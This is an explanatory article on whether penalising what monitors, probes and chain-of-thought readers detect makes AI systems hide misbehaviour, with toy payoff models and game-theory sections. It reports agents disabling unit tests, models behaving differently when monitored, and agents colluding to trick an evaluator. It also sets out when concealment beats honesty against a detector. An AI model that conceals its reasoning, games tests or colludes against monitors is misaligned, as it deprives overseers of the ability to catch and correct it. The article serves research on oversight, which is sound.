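# Does training against AI interpreters make AI systems harder to understand?

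## What it means to train a system against its interpreter

Developers train modern AI systems instead of programming them line by line, so people can't tell from a system's design what it will do in a given case, or why. They find out by examining the text it writes, the actions it takes and, more and more, the numbers it computes internally. An *interpreter* is any person, model or tool that infers from such evidence what a system is doing or why.

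The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) explains why this kind of reading matters. AI agents now use tools, run code and work on open-ended tasks by themselves, so overseers need to notice mistakes and unauthorised actions early enough to step in. But what an interpreter finds often affects what happens to the system. A suspicious answer may get a lower score in training, or a suspicious model may never be released to the public. Researchers disagree about whether this makes systems behave better or leaves their behaviour much the same and makes them harder to read.

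### Training, and the tools for reading its results

Most of the disagreement concerns reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a task many times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ, and a grader scores each attempt. In a coding task, the score, or reward, may depend simply on whether the code passes its unit tests, which are small programs that check it. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make whatever happened in high-scoring attempts slightly more likely, and the process repeats. *Optimization pressure* is the resulting push towards whatever scores better. Because this push depends only on the score, it favors an attempt that disables the tests as much as one that fixes the bug, unless the grader can tell them apart. Researchers call the first kind of success *reward hacking*.

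Reasoning models write text called a *chain of thought* (CoT) before they answer or act. Usually the grader scores only the final result, so the CoT can contain anything that helps. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives two reasons to expect useful information there. First, models tend to reason out loud even when they don't need to. Second, the Transformer architecture behind nearly all frontier models passes information up through a fixed stack of layers for each word, and information can return to the lower layers only when the model writes a word and reads it on the next pass. A long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to run through the text.

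*Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a coding agent that was given a half-finished repository and told to make all the unit tests pass. The agent wrote openly in its CoT that a short function would skip every test, and then it added the function.

OpenAI caught the agent with a *monitor*, an interpreter that flags misbehaviour. The monitor was another language model, GPT-4o, given a simple prompt and access to the agent's CoT, actions and final output. It caught far more cheating than a monitor that saw only the actions. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that language-model monitors now commonly review an agent's actions, its CoT, or both.

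A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations rather than its text. Activations are the numbers the model computes while it processes its input. Researchers first used probes to diagnose what information a model holds and where, and have since turned them into safety monitors, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) recounts. Probes are appealing partly because they need little extra compute, since they reuse numbers the model computes anyway.

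*Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* applies the idea to code from AI agents. Teams that deploy the most popular agents cannot see those agents' internals, but they can have an open model review the code these agents write and then read the reviewer's activations. The researchers fitted one linear probe per reviewer on pairs of vulnerable and repaired Python functions, and tested it on real vulnerabilities of types absent from its training. The probe picked up signs of vulnerabilities that did not appear in the reviewer's answer. Where developers can see inside the agent itself, a probe may even catch deception that does not appear in the text, as *Telling FIBS* (2026) found, though direct comparisons between probes and text monitors have had mixed results.

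A high probe score does not by itself show that a probe reveals a model's thinking. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a model reread its own security analyses and trained probes to detect which reasoning steps each analysis contained. The probes reached an AUC between 0.84 and 0.98. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. A classifier given only the text did about as well as the probes.

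### Legible, faithful, monitorable

People who call a system "transparent" may mean any of three things.

*Legibility* is how easily an interpreter can understand what a system writes or computes. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) grades the legibility of a chain of thought (CoT) from 0, for gibberish or a language other than the user's, to 4, for text that a human can follow easily. It separately grades *coverage*, which is whether the CoT contains all the reasoning a reader would need to reach the same answer. A CoT in the wrong language can score 0 for legibility and still get full marks for coverage.

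Text is *faithful* if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Li and colleagues count a step as faithful only if the activations encode its content and that encoding helps cause the output. Nobody can yet fully check this for a large model.

*Monitorability* is how well an interpreter can predict a property of a system's behaviour, such as cheating, from what it can see.

A CoT can be monitorable without being fully faithful, and the reverse is also true. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that multiplies two long numbers without writing down that 2×2=4. Its CoT is not fully faithful because it omits part of the computation, but a monitor that can do basic multiplication can still follow the work. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the converse example of a perfectly faithful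 CoT in French, which is useless to a monitor that can't read French.

Reasoning written in plain English is not guaranteed to be monitorable either. One model in the study by Li and colleagues wrote that stray null characters in a string would make a program write past the end of its memory. This was wrong because the functions that measure and copy the string all stop at the same null character. The human experts rejected the claim, but three language models acting as a jury all accepted it, even though they had the code, the reasoning and the reference answer. Across 59 such analyses, the jury picked the right label 42% of the time, while always choosing the most common label would have been right 53% of the time.

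Monitorability therefore depends on both the system and the reader. A change in either may cause it to drop, so to find out how training changed the system, researchers have to keep the reader the same.

The distinction also affects what to look for. *Concealment* means keeping a behaviour while removing the signs by which an interpreter would recognise it. The text can remain legible, since a fluent, dull CoT that never mentions the system's plan is easy to read. A *private code* is a different failure, in which the system uses a mapping between text and meaning that outside readers do not share. Korbak and colleagues consider this imaginable, but think that training on human text makes models use words much as people do.

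### Four routes from the reader to the system

An interpreter can shape a system in four ways, but only some of them count as training against it. A workable test is whether the system scores better, or is kept, because the interpreter's conclusion was favourable, regardless of whether that conclusion is true.

**Direct grading**, the plainest case of training against an interpreter, makes the monitor's verdict part of the reward, so an attempt earns less if the monitor flags it. An attempt can avoid the penalty equally well by not cheating or by cheating without leaving a sign the monitor can recognise. When OpenAI tried direct grading on coding agents, the agents cheated less often, but the monitor missed almost all of the cheating that remained. Developers have also graded reasoning by accident.

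Direct grading includes some well-meant practices. *Process supervision* rewards good reasoning steps as well as good answers, and the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) says it may turn out to be the right approach even if it makes systems somewhat harder to monitor. If a judge decides which steps look valid, the system is rewarded for steps that look valid, so the test applies. A length penalty also puts pressure on the CoT, and may well remove useful information from it, but it differs because a word count involves no conclusions that a system could exploit.

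**Selection** means using the verdict to choose which models or training runs to keep, without changing the reward. A company might train several versions and release the one with the fewest flags. Or its engineers might read CoTs to find reward hacks, fix the training tasks and start again, so that the hacks that survive are the ones that don't show up in any CoT. Korbak and colleagues describe this as evolutionary pressure across training runs. Selection passes the test, but the pressure is much weaker than in direct grading, which can use a verdict on every attempt. Choosing one run out of eight conveys three bits in total.

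Selection can also favour systems that are easier to monitor. Korbak and colleagues suggest that developers go back to an earlier version of a model if monitorability falls during training. That choice favours systems that let a monitor reach *correct* conclusions, so it does not select against the monitor.

**Spillover** is a change in the CoT caused by rewards that scored only the output. The same parameters produce both, so training that changes one can change the other. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes another mechanism, in which a model may reach high-reward answers more easily if it avoids lines of reasoning that tend to end badly. Whether spillover counts as training against an interpreter depends on which interpreter is meant. The training may be against whoever judges the output, but any harm to the CoT monitor is a side effect, because the monitor's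 verdict did not affect the reward.

**Adaptation** needs no reward. The system behaves differently because it has evidence, perhaps from its instructions, that somebody is reading it. UK AISI has found that models sometimes perform differently depending on whether they are monitored, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). How far a model can adapt depends partly on its *CoT controllability*, meaning how well it can shape its CoT as instructed while still doing the task. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* described this ability as low across frontier models. By November, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) had found that RL and training on model-generated text can raise it. Adaptation on its own does not meet the test, since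 nothing in training rewarded it. If earlier training did reward it, it is a delayed result of direct grading or selection.

Training can put optimization pressure on a CoT without training the system against its interpreter. For example, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) applies strong pressure by rewarding CoTs for being informative about the model's own output, but it uses no monitor in the process.

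### Scoring monitorability

Guan and colleagues score a monitor by two rates. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of runs with some property, say cheating, that the monitor flags. The *true negative rate* (TNR) is the share of runs without the property that it clears. Their metric is the product:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

The name comes from the geometric mean of the two rates, which the researchers square to penalize failures more. A monitor that flips a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, one that flags everything scores zero because it clears nothing, and one with both rates at 99% scores 0.98.

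Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 coding tasks and cheats on 200. The monitor flags 160 of the cheating runs (TPR 0.80) and clears 760 of the 800 honest ones (TNR 0.95), so the score, TPR times TNR, is 0.76. After further training, the agent cheats on 40 of 1,000 tasks. The monitor flags 4 of these runs (TPR 0.10) and clears 912 of the 960 honest ones (TNR 0.95 again), so the score falls to 0.095.

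| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with cheating | 200 | 40 |
| Runs the monitor flags | 200 | 52 |
| Cheats the monitor misses | 40 | 36 |
| Accuracy | 92.0% | 91.6% |
| g-mean² | 0.76 | 0.095 |

A manager who watched only flags and accuracy would be pleased. Yet nearly as many cheats get through as before.

Accuracy is misleading here because it depends on how common cheating is, and training changes that. F1, a popular score that combines the share of cheats caught with the share of flags that are correct, has the same problem. If a detector catches 99% of cheats and correctly clears 99% of honest runs, its F1 is 0.99 when half the runs are cheats but about 0.66 when one in a hundred is. The product of those two rates is 0.98 in both cases.

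All of this presupposes that somebody knows which runs were cheats without asking the monitor. Guan and colleagues get that knowledge in three ways. Some of their coding tasks are impossible, so an agent whose tests all pass must have tampered with something. Some of their mathematics and physics problems have only a few known solutions, and the monitor has to find one of these in the reasoning behind a correct answer. (Here the researchers set the TNR to 1, since a wrong answer does not prove that the model used none of the solutions.)

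The remaining tests change one thing in the prompt and compare the model's answers. Suppose a model picks a certain answer 25% of the time by guessing, and 85% of the time after a hint. The hint must then explain at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, or 71% of the cases where the model picks that answer after the hint. Nobody can tell which cases those are, so a monitor gets a full sensitivity score if it attributes the answer to the hint at least 71% of the time. This standard is lenient because the hint may explain more of the cases. If the model follows the hint in 80% of runs and guesses in the rest, the hint explains 94% of them.

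The metric is also unreliable when the behaviour is rare. In one test of whether models give wrong answers on purpose, monitorability seemed to fall late in an RL run. Guan and colleagues later traced the fall to noise. The behaviour had almost disappeared, and the monitor was penalised for not detecting it in cases where it had not happened.

### The question and three answers

Training a system against its interpreter means letting the interpreter's verdicts affect which behaviour training reinforces or which version the developers keep. To test the effect, we can compare two copies of a model trained on the same tasks to the same level of skill, with the verdicts affecting only one of them. The question is whether that copy ends up less monitorable than the other, both to that interpreter and to others that played no part in its training. The copies need to be equally skilled because abler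 models might be harder to read however they got their abilities. Counting the interpreter's flags is not enough to answer the question, because the number could fall either because the model became more honest or because it got better at concealment.

One view is that a system penalised for what a monitor sees learns to stop showing it, whether or not its underlying behaviour changes. A second view is that the same kind of training can make a system more open or more hidden, depending on what it stands to gain from being understood. A third view is that growing capability is the main cause of systems becoming harder to understand. Pachocki and colleagues expect models to become harder to monitor through their CoT as they scale, because they can shape that text better and can also do more without writing any reasoning first (their *no-CoT capability*).

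## The view that penalising what is seen teaches concealment

This view is older than reasoning models. In *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence to kill everyone, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability" (item 27). His reasoning was that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts selects partly for better thoughts and partly for "unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect". Both quotations are from the version that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) last updated in 2025.

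Yudkowsky claims that the same penalty partly improves a system and partly teaches it concealment.

Item 26 helps explain why anyone would be tempted to train against a detector. Yudkowsky argues that we could discover that a moderately capable system is planning to kill us and still not know how to build a more capable one that isn't. The most readily available fix is to penalise what the detector flags and keep training. Item 27 is about how this affects the detector's later warnings.

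### A choice among three policies

A small model with invented numbers shows when concealment scores highest. Suppose a system can follow one of three policies, or ways of behaving: misbehave openly, misbehave and conceal it, or work honestly. Misbehaviour earns 1 point, and detection subtracts 2. The detector catches open misbehaviour 80% of the time and concealed misbehaviour 10% of the time. The effort of concealment deducts 0.3 points. Honest work earns 0.4 points on average, perhaps because it succeeds 40% of the time at a task worth 1 point.

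Open misbehaviour: 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.6

Concealed misbehaviour: 1 − 0.1 × 2 − 0.3 = 0.5

Honest work: 0.4

Concealment wins, and it keeps winning as long as the effort costs less than 0.4.

Without the penalty, but with the detector still running, open misbehaviour in this model earns 1, concealed misbehaviour 0.7 and honest work still 0.4. The system misbehaves, but the penalty was its only reason to spend effort on hiding, so the detector now catches it 80% of the time.

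Changing one number at a time shows what would make honest work win instead:

| Change | Open | Concealed | Honest | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Concealment |
| Detector catches 99% of open misbehaviour | −0.98 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Concealment |
| Detector catches 20% of concealed misbehaviour | −0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | Honest work |
| Concealment costs 0.45 | −0.6 | 0.35 | 0.4 | Honest work |
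| Honest work earns 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Honest work |
| Detection costs 4 | −2.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | Honest work |

Training favours honest work over concealed misbehaviour only if the detector catches more than 15% of it, so getting better at catching only open misbehaviour doesn't help. Unfortunately, developers can most easily improve their detectors on open misbehaviour, because examples of it are easy to collect.

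Open misbehaviour is the best policy when the penalty for detection is below about 0.43, concealment when it is between that and 3, and honest work when it is above 3. A moderate penalty can therefore encourage concealment that a harsh one would prevent.

That assumes the detector never flags honest work. If it wrongly flags 5% of honest attempts, the penalty must now exceed 6 for honest work to score higher than concealed misbehaviour. If it flags honest work as often as concealed misbehaviour, no penalty is large enough.

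### Selection without intent

A system can learn to conceal its cheating without weighing its options. Some cheating attempts happen to leave out the sentence that a monitor would have recognised. These attempts keep their reward, so training makes the omission more likely.

Suppose that 70% of attempts start out as open misbehaviour, 25% as honest work and 5% as misbehaviour that happens to be hard to spot. In each round, training multiplies each policy's share by *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of its payoff, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

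| Round | Open | Concealed | Honest | Attempts flagged | Share of misbehaviour caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 5% | 25% | 57% | 75% |
| 5 | 1% | 24% | 74% | 4% | 14% |
| 16 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 5% | 10% |
| 40 | 0% | 92% | 8% | 9% | 10% |

The penalty at first reduces misbehaviour from 75% of attempts to 26% by round 5, and a developer who stopped there could truthfully report a big improvement. But concealment scores 0.1 more than honest work in every round, and this advantage slowly adds up. By round 40 the system misbehaves more often than it did before training, while the detector flags about a sixth as many attempts as it did then.

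The toy model leaves out generalisation from one behaviour to another. In a real network, all behaviours share the same parameters, so a penalty for cheating in one task may make the model less likely to cheat in others, whether or not the cheating is concealed. People who use such penalties mainly hope for this effect.

The last column of the table illustrates *Goodhart's law*, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, while discussing British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. The detector in the table is the same in round 40 as in round 0, but it catches a much smaller share of misbehaviour because training has changed the kind of misbehaviour it has to catch.

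Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* extends the worry to safety testing in general. A developer can easily train against something it meant to reserve for evaluation, and its tests may then mislead it badly. For example, a model trained on honeypots, which are tests that offer it a tempting chance to misbehave, might just get better at recognising tests.

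*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* compares the process to natural selection. Training against a detector removes the bad behaviours it can catch, training for new capabilities produces more, and the cycle repeats. After many rounds, the remaining bad behaviours are adapted to escape the detector. The proposed remedy is to run evaluations on the version of the model from before any training on interpretability tools, and to require the company to make that version as widely available as the new one.

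Deliberate deception would make the problem worse. *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns that an AI that knows it is being tested might stop showing worrying behaviour where overseers can see it, even if the underlying tendency remains. But the argument from selection would hold even if no current model had ever tried to deceive anyone.

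### The rule against grading reasoning

In 2025 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz turned the argument into a rule. According to Long's *Can reasoning models avoid the most forbidden technique*, Mowshowitz told developers to train only on a model's final output. He said they should never train on the method that produced it, or on the technique they use to analyse that method, because they need that technique to detect misbehaviour. He called breaking this rule "The Most Forbidden Technique".

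Korbak and colleagues explain more fully what the rule protects in a position paper written by researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and elsewhere. The paper is endorsed by Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, among others. They point out that reinforcement learning shapes a reasoning model's CoT, much like its activations, only through its contribution to the final answer. The CoT may therefore contain things that training punishes in the output, such as an intention to misbehave. This does not apply when a user asks an ordinary chat model to think step by step, because training has pushed that reasoning to look helpful and harmless, like everything else the model writes.

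The paper calls this opportunity fragile because it may depend on how developers train models today. It could be lost if developers grade the CoT, or through spillover. The paper also warns that the CoT could drift away from readable English as developers scale up training that rewards only results and use less data that humans wrote or judged. New architectures might also let models reason at length in their activations, without writing anything. Neither of these last two dangers involves penalising a thought, so the paper only partly endorses Yudkowsky's argument.

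The paper's recommendations for developers are also fairly mild. It says they should develop standard evaluations of monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the reports that accompany new models), and consider the scores when deciding what to train and deploy. It does not call for a ban on grading reasoning, and it says a developer could reasonably accept process supervision that made a model much better aligned and only slightly less monitorable. It also cautions that a firm commitment to preserve CoTs in their current form might rule out safety methods that work better.

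OpenAI has gone further. Its chief scientist writes in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that the company has tried to maintain a rule of not supervising the reasoning process since its first reasoning models. The rationale is that if training rewards only the outcome of reasoning, the model has no direct incentive to hide misaligned aims from its CoT. When OpenAI explained this in December 2025, it compared the CoT to a person's private thoughts, which nobody punishes as "thought crimes". In 2026 it restated its commitment not to put direct optimization pressure on the CoTs of its frontier reasoning models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends the softer norm that developers should, all else equal, prefer not to train CoTs to "look nice".

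A slightly odd consequence of the rule is that developers hide a model's reasoning from everyone else to keep it honest for themselves. According to Pachocki, OpenAI hid the CoT of its o1-preview model mainly to protect it from supervision pressure in the long run, and only secondarily to stop others from training their models on it. The Frontier Model Forum declines to recommend publishing CoTs, because publishing them would push companies to sanitise them. Korbak and colleagues take no position, noting that users who can read a CoT could report problems, but that a company might then train the CoT to look safe to avoid legal trouble or embarrassment.

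Not all companies have followed the rule, and attempts to follow it have sometimes failed. Redwood Research reports that Anthropic had unclear priorities about training against the CoT at the time of Claude Opus 4, and that technical errors later exposed the reasoning of several Claude models to the reward. It adds that Anthropic's risk reports did not rely much on CoT monitorability, so protecting it was not a top priority.

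Even a company that cares strongly may find the rule hard to apply. Pachocki says that models increasingly mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AIs. OpenAI has to supervise many of these interactions, which makes it harder to separate what it grades from what it leaves alone.

### Can training find concealment by small steps?

In the model above, a policy that starts with a share of exactly zero stays at zero, because training can't reinforce behaviour that never occurs in any attempt. So if a system can't misbehave without writing its plan in plain words, the penalty can only select for honesty.

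OpenAI's 2026 study of CoT controllability gives this objection some support. It tested 13 reasoning models on more than 13,000 purpose-built tasks, each of which paired a benchmark problem with an instruction about the CoT, such as to avoid certain keywords. The frontier models followed the instruction between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Often a model still failed to follow the instruction after its CoT had mentioned the failure.

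People who hold the concealment view can answer that this tests the wrong thing. A model that can't change its reasoning on request may still vary it by chance, and selection needs only a little chance variation. If concealed misbehaviour starts out as one attempt in a million instead of one in twenty, it overtakes honest work after about 124 rounds instead of 16. OpenAI itself says that low controllability does not rule out damage from direct pressure on the chain of thought.

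Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* argues that even a tiny fraction of a frontier training run could plausibly contain more reinforcement learning than almost any published experiment on how quickly monitorability degrades. If so, small experiments that find no concealment are weak evidence that a large run wouldn't produce it.

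Controllability has also risen since then. Mowshowitz's *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026) quotes OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which compares CoTs between 750 and 1,250 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Astra successfully controlled 60.9% of them. Of two earlier models, GPT-5.6 Sol managed 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking only 1.7%.

Models still seem unable to conceal some kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI gave Astra secret mathematical side tasks that it could not do without written reasoning, and a monitor that saw both the CoT and the actions always detected them. OpenAI concludes that the risk may be largely limited to misbehaviour that requires no CoT. Mowshowitz thinks this is too comforting. He points out that someone plotting a revolution can make good use of a notebook that the secret police will read, by writing down train schedules and leaving out the revolution. His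 objection is fair when the written part of a plan looks innocent by itself, but not when the incriminating step is the one that the model can't do without written reasoning.

### Can developers change the detector?

The toy model also assumes that the detector never changes, whereas real developers can improve it or keep a second one in reserve. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026) makes the most careful case of this kind. The post argues that all alignment training has to optimise some measurable stand-in for good behaviour, so there is no reason to rule out measures of a model's internals in advance. It argues that developers should instead avoid training on every measure they have, because that leaves nothing independent to check the result, a point it credits to the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo.

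Probes are well suited to this because developers can hold back probes fitted on different data or at different layers, and can fit fresh ones after training. CoT monitors are less suitable, because if training moves a computation out of the text and into the activations, every monitor that reads only the text will miss it. The post therefore defends training against probes but not training against CoT monitors. So on CoTs, a leading critic of the blanket ban takes a position close to OpenAI's existing policy.

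The obvious reply is that independence is hard to establish. According to the post itself, two measures may have the same blind spots, or may degrade together when training optimises against one of them. And if a reserve detector raises an alarm and the developers retrain until the alarm stops, they are selecting against that detector too, so it is no longer in reserve.

Companies could stop, or go back to an earlier version, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that they will take warnings seriously enough. Their supplement uses the example of OceanGate, which fitted its *Titan* submersible with acoustic sensors and strain gauges to warn of hull failure. In July 2022, after passengers heard a loud bang, the instruments recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull. OceanGate kept diving, and in June 2023 the hull imploded and killed everyone aboard. This is a good argument against counting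 on a reserve detector, but it has little to do with item 27, because OceanGate failed to understand readings from gauges that nothing had corrupted.

### Does honest work have to pay less?

Concealment beats honest work in the model because its reward is 0.5, compared with 0.4 for honest work. In many tasks, honest work may be easy and well rewarded, and a penalty is then much more likely to have the effect developers want.

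*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* cites work by Prasad and colleagues, who used probes as a source of reward to train a model to make fewer false claims. With the probes also running alongside it, the trained model was 58% less likely to hallucinate than the original, and the probes still worked after training. The post suggests that this went well because the model could easily learn to be honest, by stating the facts it knows and otherwise admitting that it doesn't know. The result is strong evidence that training on a detector doesn't always ruin it, but weaker evidence about tasks that a model would fail by being honest.

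Those tasks are hard to avoid. In reinforcement learning, a model learns little from problems it always solves, because every attempt gets the same score, so developers look for problems it often fails. Suppose honest attempts succeed 90% of the time on easy tasks and 40% on hard ones. A system that can tell easy tasks from hard ones scores best by working honestly on the easy ones and concealing misbehaviour on the hard ones, and an evaluation of mostly easy tasks would show almost no misbehaviour.

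Pachocki describes a related danger. If developers train a model whose thoughts are generally aligned enough on very hard objectives, it can learn motivated reasoning, adjusting its aligned-seeming thoughts as needed to reach the goal. He believes recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model were probably an example.

Developers can narrow the gap by rewarding systems for admitting failure. Suppose an honest success still earns 1 point, but an admitted failure now earns partial credit. If honest attempts succeed 40% of the time, a credit of 0.17 is enough to make honesty score better than concealment, since 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.17 is slightly more than the 0.5 that concealment earns on average. If they succeed only 10% of the time, the credit has to exceed 0.44, and on an impossible task it has to exceed 0.5.

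## The view that payoffs decide between openness and hiding

The second view holds that interpreters have no fixed effect on the systems they read, because optimization pressure will make a system easier to understand if it scores better when others understand it, and harder if it scores worse. One case behind this view is a system that can earn partial credit for admitting failure. It gets the credit only if the grader understands the admission, so it gains from being understood. On this view, Yudkowsky is right about penalties, but being understood can also have other consequences.

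The best arguments for this view come from game theory, economics and biology, where people studied the question long before language models existed.

### Two games against the same reader

Suppose that another player predicts your next move and is right with probability *p*. In matching pennies, each of you chooses heads or tails. You are the evader, so you win a point if the choices differ and lose a point if they match. Your average payoff is

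(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−1) = 1 − 2p

Now suppose that the two of you are trying to meet at one of two railway stations and can't phone each other. You both win a point if you choose the same station and lose a point if you don't. Your average payoff is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

If a reader predicts your choice correctly 75% of the time, you lose half a point per round on average in matching pennies and gain half a point in the station game. Training that reinforces whatever scores best will therefore make players less predictable in matching pennies and more predictable in the station game.

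John von Neumann, who founded game theory in the 1920s, worked out how well the evader can do. If you play heads 60% of the time, a reader who knows only that will always guess heads and be right 60% of the time, so you lose 0.2 points per round on average. If you toss a fair coin, *p* is 0.5 however much the reader knows about you, and you break even. In their 1944 book on game theory, von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern explained randomizing as protection against being found out, because your opponent can't discover a choice that you don't know yourself.

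An evader who decides by tossing a coin can publish that rule without losing anything. People can therefore fully understand a system's method and still be unable to predict its next action, so unpredictability alone doesn't show that a system is opaque.

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a commitment works only if the other side knows about it, which gives the person making it a reason to be open. The usual illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, provided the other driver sees it.

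Suppose winning is worth 1 point, losing −1, a crash −10, and both swerving 0. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window scores 1 if the other driver sees it and swerves. If the other driver doesn't see it, they drive straight half the time, and the first driver averages −4.5. If the first driver swerves instead, the average is −0.5. Throwing away the wheel is therefore better only if the other driver has at least a 73% chance of seeing it. Although the two drivers want opposite things, the one who commits needs the other to know, so a conflict of interests is not enough to make hiding the better choice.

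Businesses use the same device. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of sellers who promise to match any competitor's price. No seller can then win customers by undercutting the others, so each does best by charging what a monopolist would. The promise works because competitors can read it, and customers pay higher prices as a result.

A deployed AI system may have to play both kinds of game with the same text. Its users want to follow its reasoning so that they can work with it, while a monitor reads the same reasoning to decide whether to penalise it. Suppose that training contains 95 tasks that work like the station game, worth 1 point each, and 5 that work like matching pennies, worth 20 points each. If the system can't tell them apart, its total payoff is

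95 × (2p − 1) + 100 × (1 − 2p) = 5 × (1 − 2p)

and the pressure is towards hiding, although 95% of the tasks reward openness. If it can tell them apart, it does best by being clear in the first kind and unreadable in the second.

### Programs that read each other

Computer programs can make the kind of commitment Schelling had in mind, because another program can inspect their code. The standard test case is the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 2 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other player does, defecting earns one more point, so rational players defect and end up with 1 each.

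Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, changed what the players choose. Each player now submits a program, and each program can read the other before acting. He borrowed an idea from von Neumann's work on computers, which is that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can read. The players can then submit this program:

If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

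If both players submit this program, the files match and each player gets 2 points. A player who submits anything else faces a program that defects, and so gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so the pair is an equilibrium. The players can therefore cooperate in a single round without trust, reputation or future punishment. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the program to a 1984 paper by McAfee, which came before Tennenholtz's work.

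The trick is fragile because it rewards programs for being identical more than for being understood. Adding a comment to one copy of the code is enough to make the other copy defect, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out. Later work replaced comparing files with something closer to understanding the code. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) uses mathematical logic to build programs that cooperate with partners whose code differs from their own, but never with a program that defects against them. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer instead study programs that run their opponents, so two programs that act the same are treated the same.

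The best-known program that relies on proofs is DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none. It therefore cooperates with a program that always cooperates and defects against one that always defects. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if the maximum length is large enough, even though each must first prove that the other will cooperate.

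This is the clearest case of selection for legibility in the theory. Suppose a program would cooperate with DupocBot, but its code is so tangled that no short proof of this exists. DupocBot defects, and the program gets no points. The same program written clearly would get 2 points.

Being able to read each other makes cooperation possible for the players, but does not guarantee it or a fair result. Tennenholtz also proved that programs of this kind can sustain any outcome the players could produce by their choices, as long as each player gets at least what the others could hold them down to. In the dilemma above, that minimum is 1 point. In one equilibrium, the first player cooperates half the time and the second always cooperates, so they average 2.5 points and 1 point, respectively. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium.

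Real AI systems rarely see each other's complete code. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) therefore give each program only a belief about its opponent, which can range from complete knowledge to none. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency raised the amount of cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain. It also raised the amount that emerged from replicator dynamics, a model of evolution in which a program's share of the population grows if it earns more than the others. This process is much like the rounds of training in the toy model of concealment, except that here it selects for openness.

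Duclaux and colleagues regard this as a danger. In their application, the two players are AI agents that developers assign to monitor each other, and "cooperation" means that neither reports the other. They mention a recent incident involving the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents worked together to trick an evaluator and some ended their own runs to get information for others. The payoffs in such a case favour agents that other agents can read, whether or not people can read them.

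### Training an agent to share or hide its goal

In program equilibrium, people write the programs. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, gave an early demonstration that reinforcement learning can push a system in either direction. They trained an agent called Alice, who knows which of two goals carries the reward. A second agent, Bob, doesn't know and has to work it out by watching her. Alice's training maximised

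J = E[r] + β × I(A; G | S)

The first term is the reward Alice can expect from her task. The second is the *mutual information* between her action *A* and her goal *G*, given her current state *S*. It measures how much an observer who can see where Alice is learns about her goal from her next action. The number β sets how much this counts compared with the reward. Revealing her goal raises Alice's total score when β is positive and lowers it when β is negative.

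With two equally likely goals, one on the left and one on the right, an observer starts with one bit of uncertainty. If Alice always steps towards her goal, her step conveys the whole bit. If she steps towards it only 90% of the time, her step conveys about 0.53 bits. If she behaves identically under both goals, it conveys nothing. Strouse and colleagues calculate the term by comparing what Alice does under her present goal with her "habit", which is her average behaviour across all goals. The more the two differ, the more she reveals about her goal.

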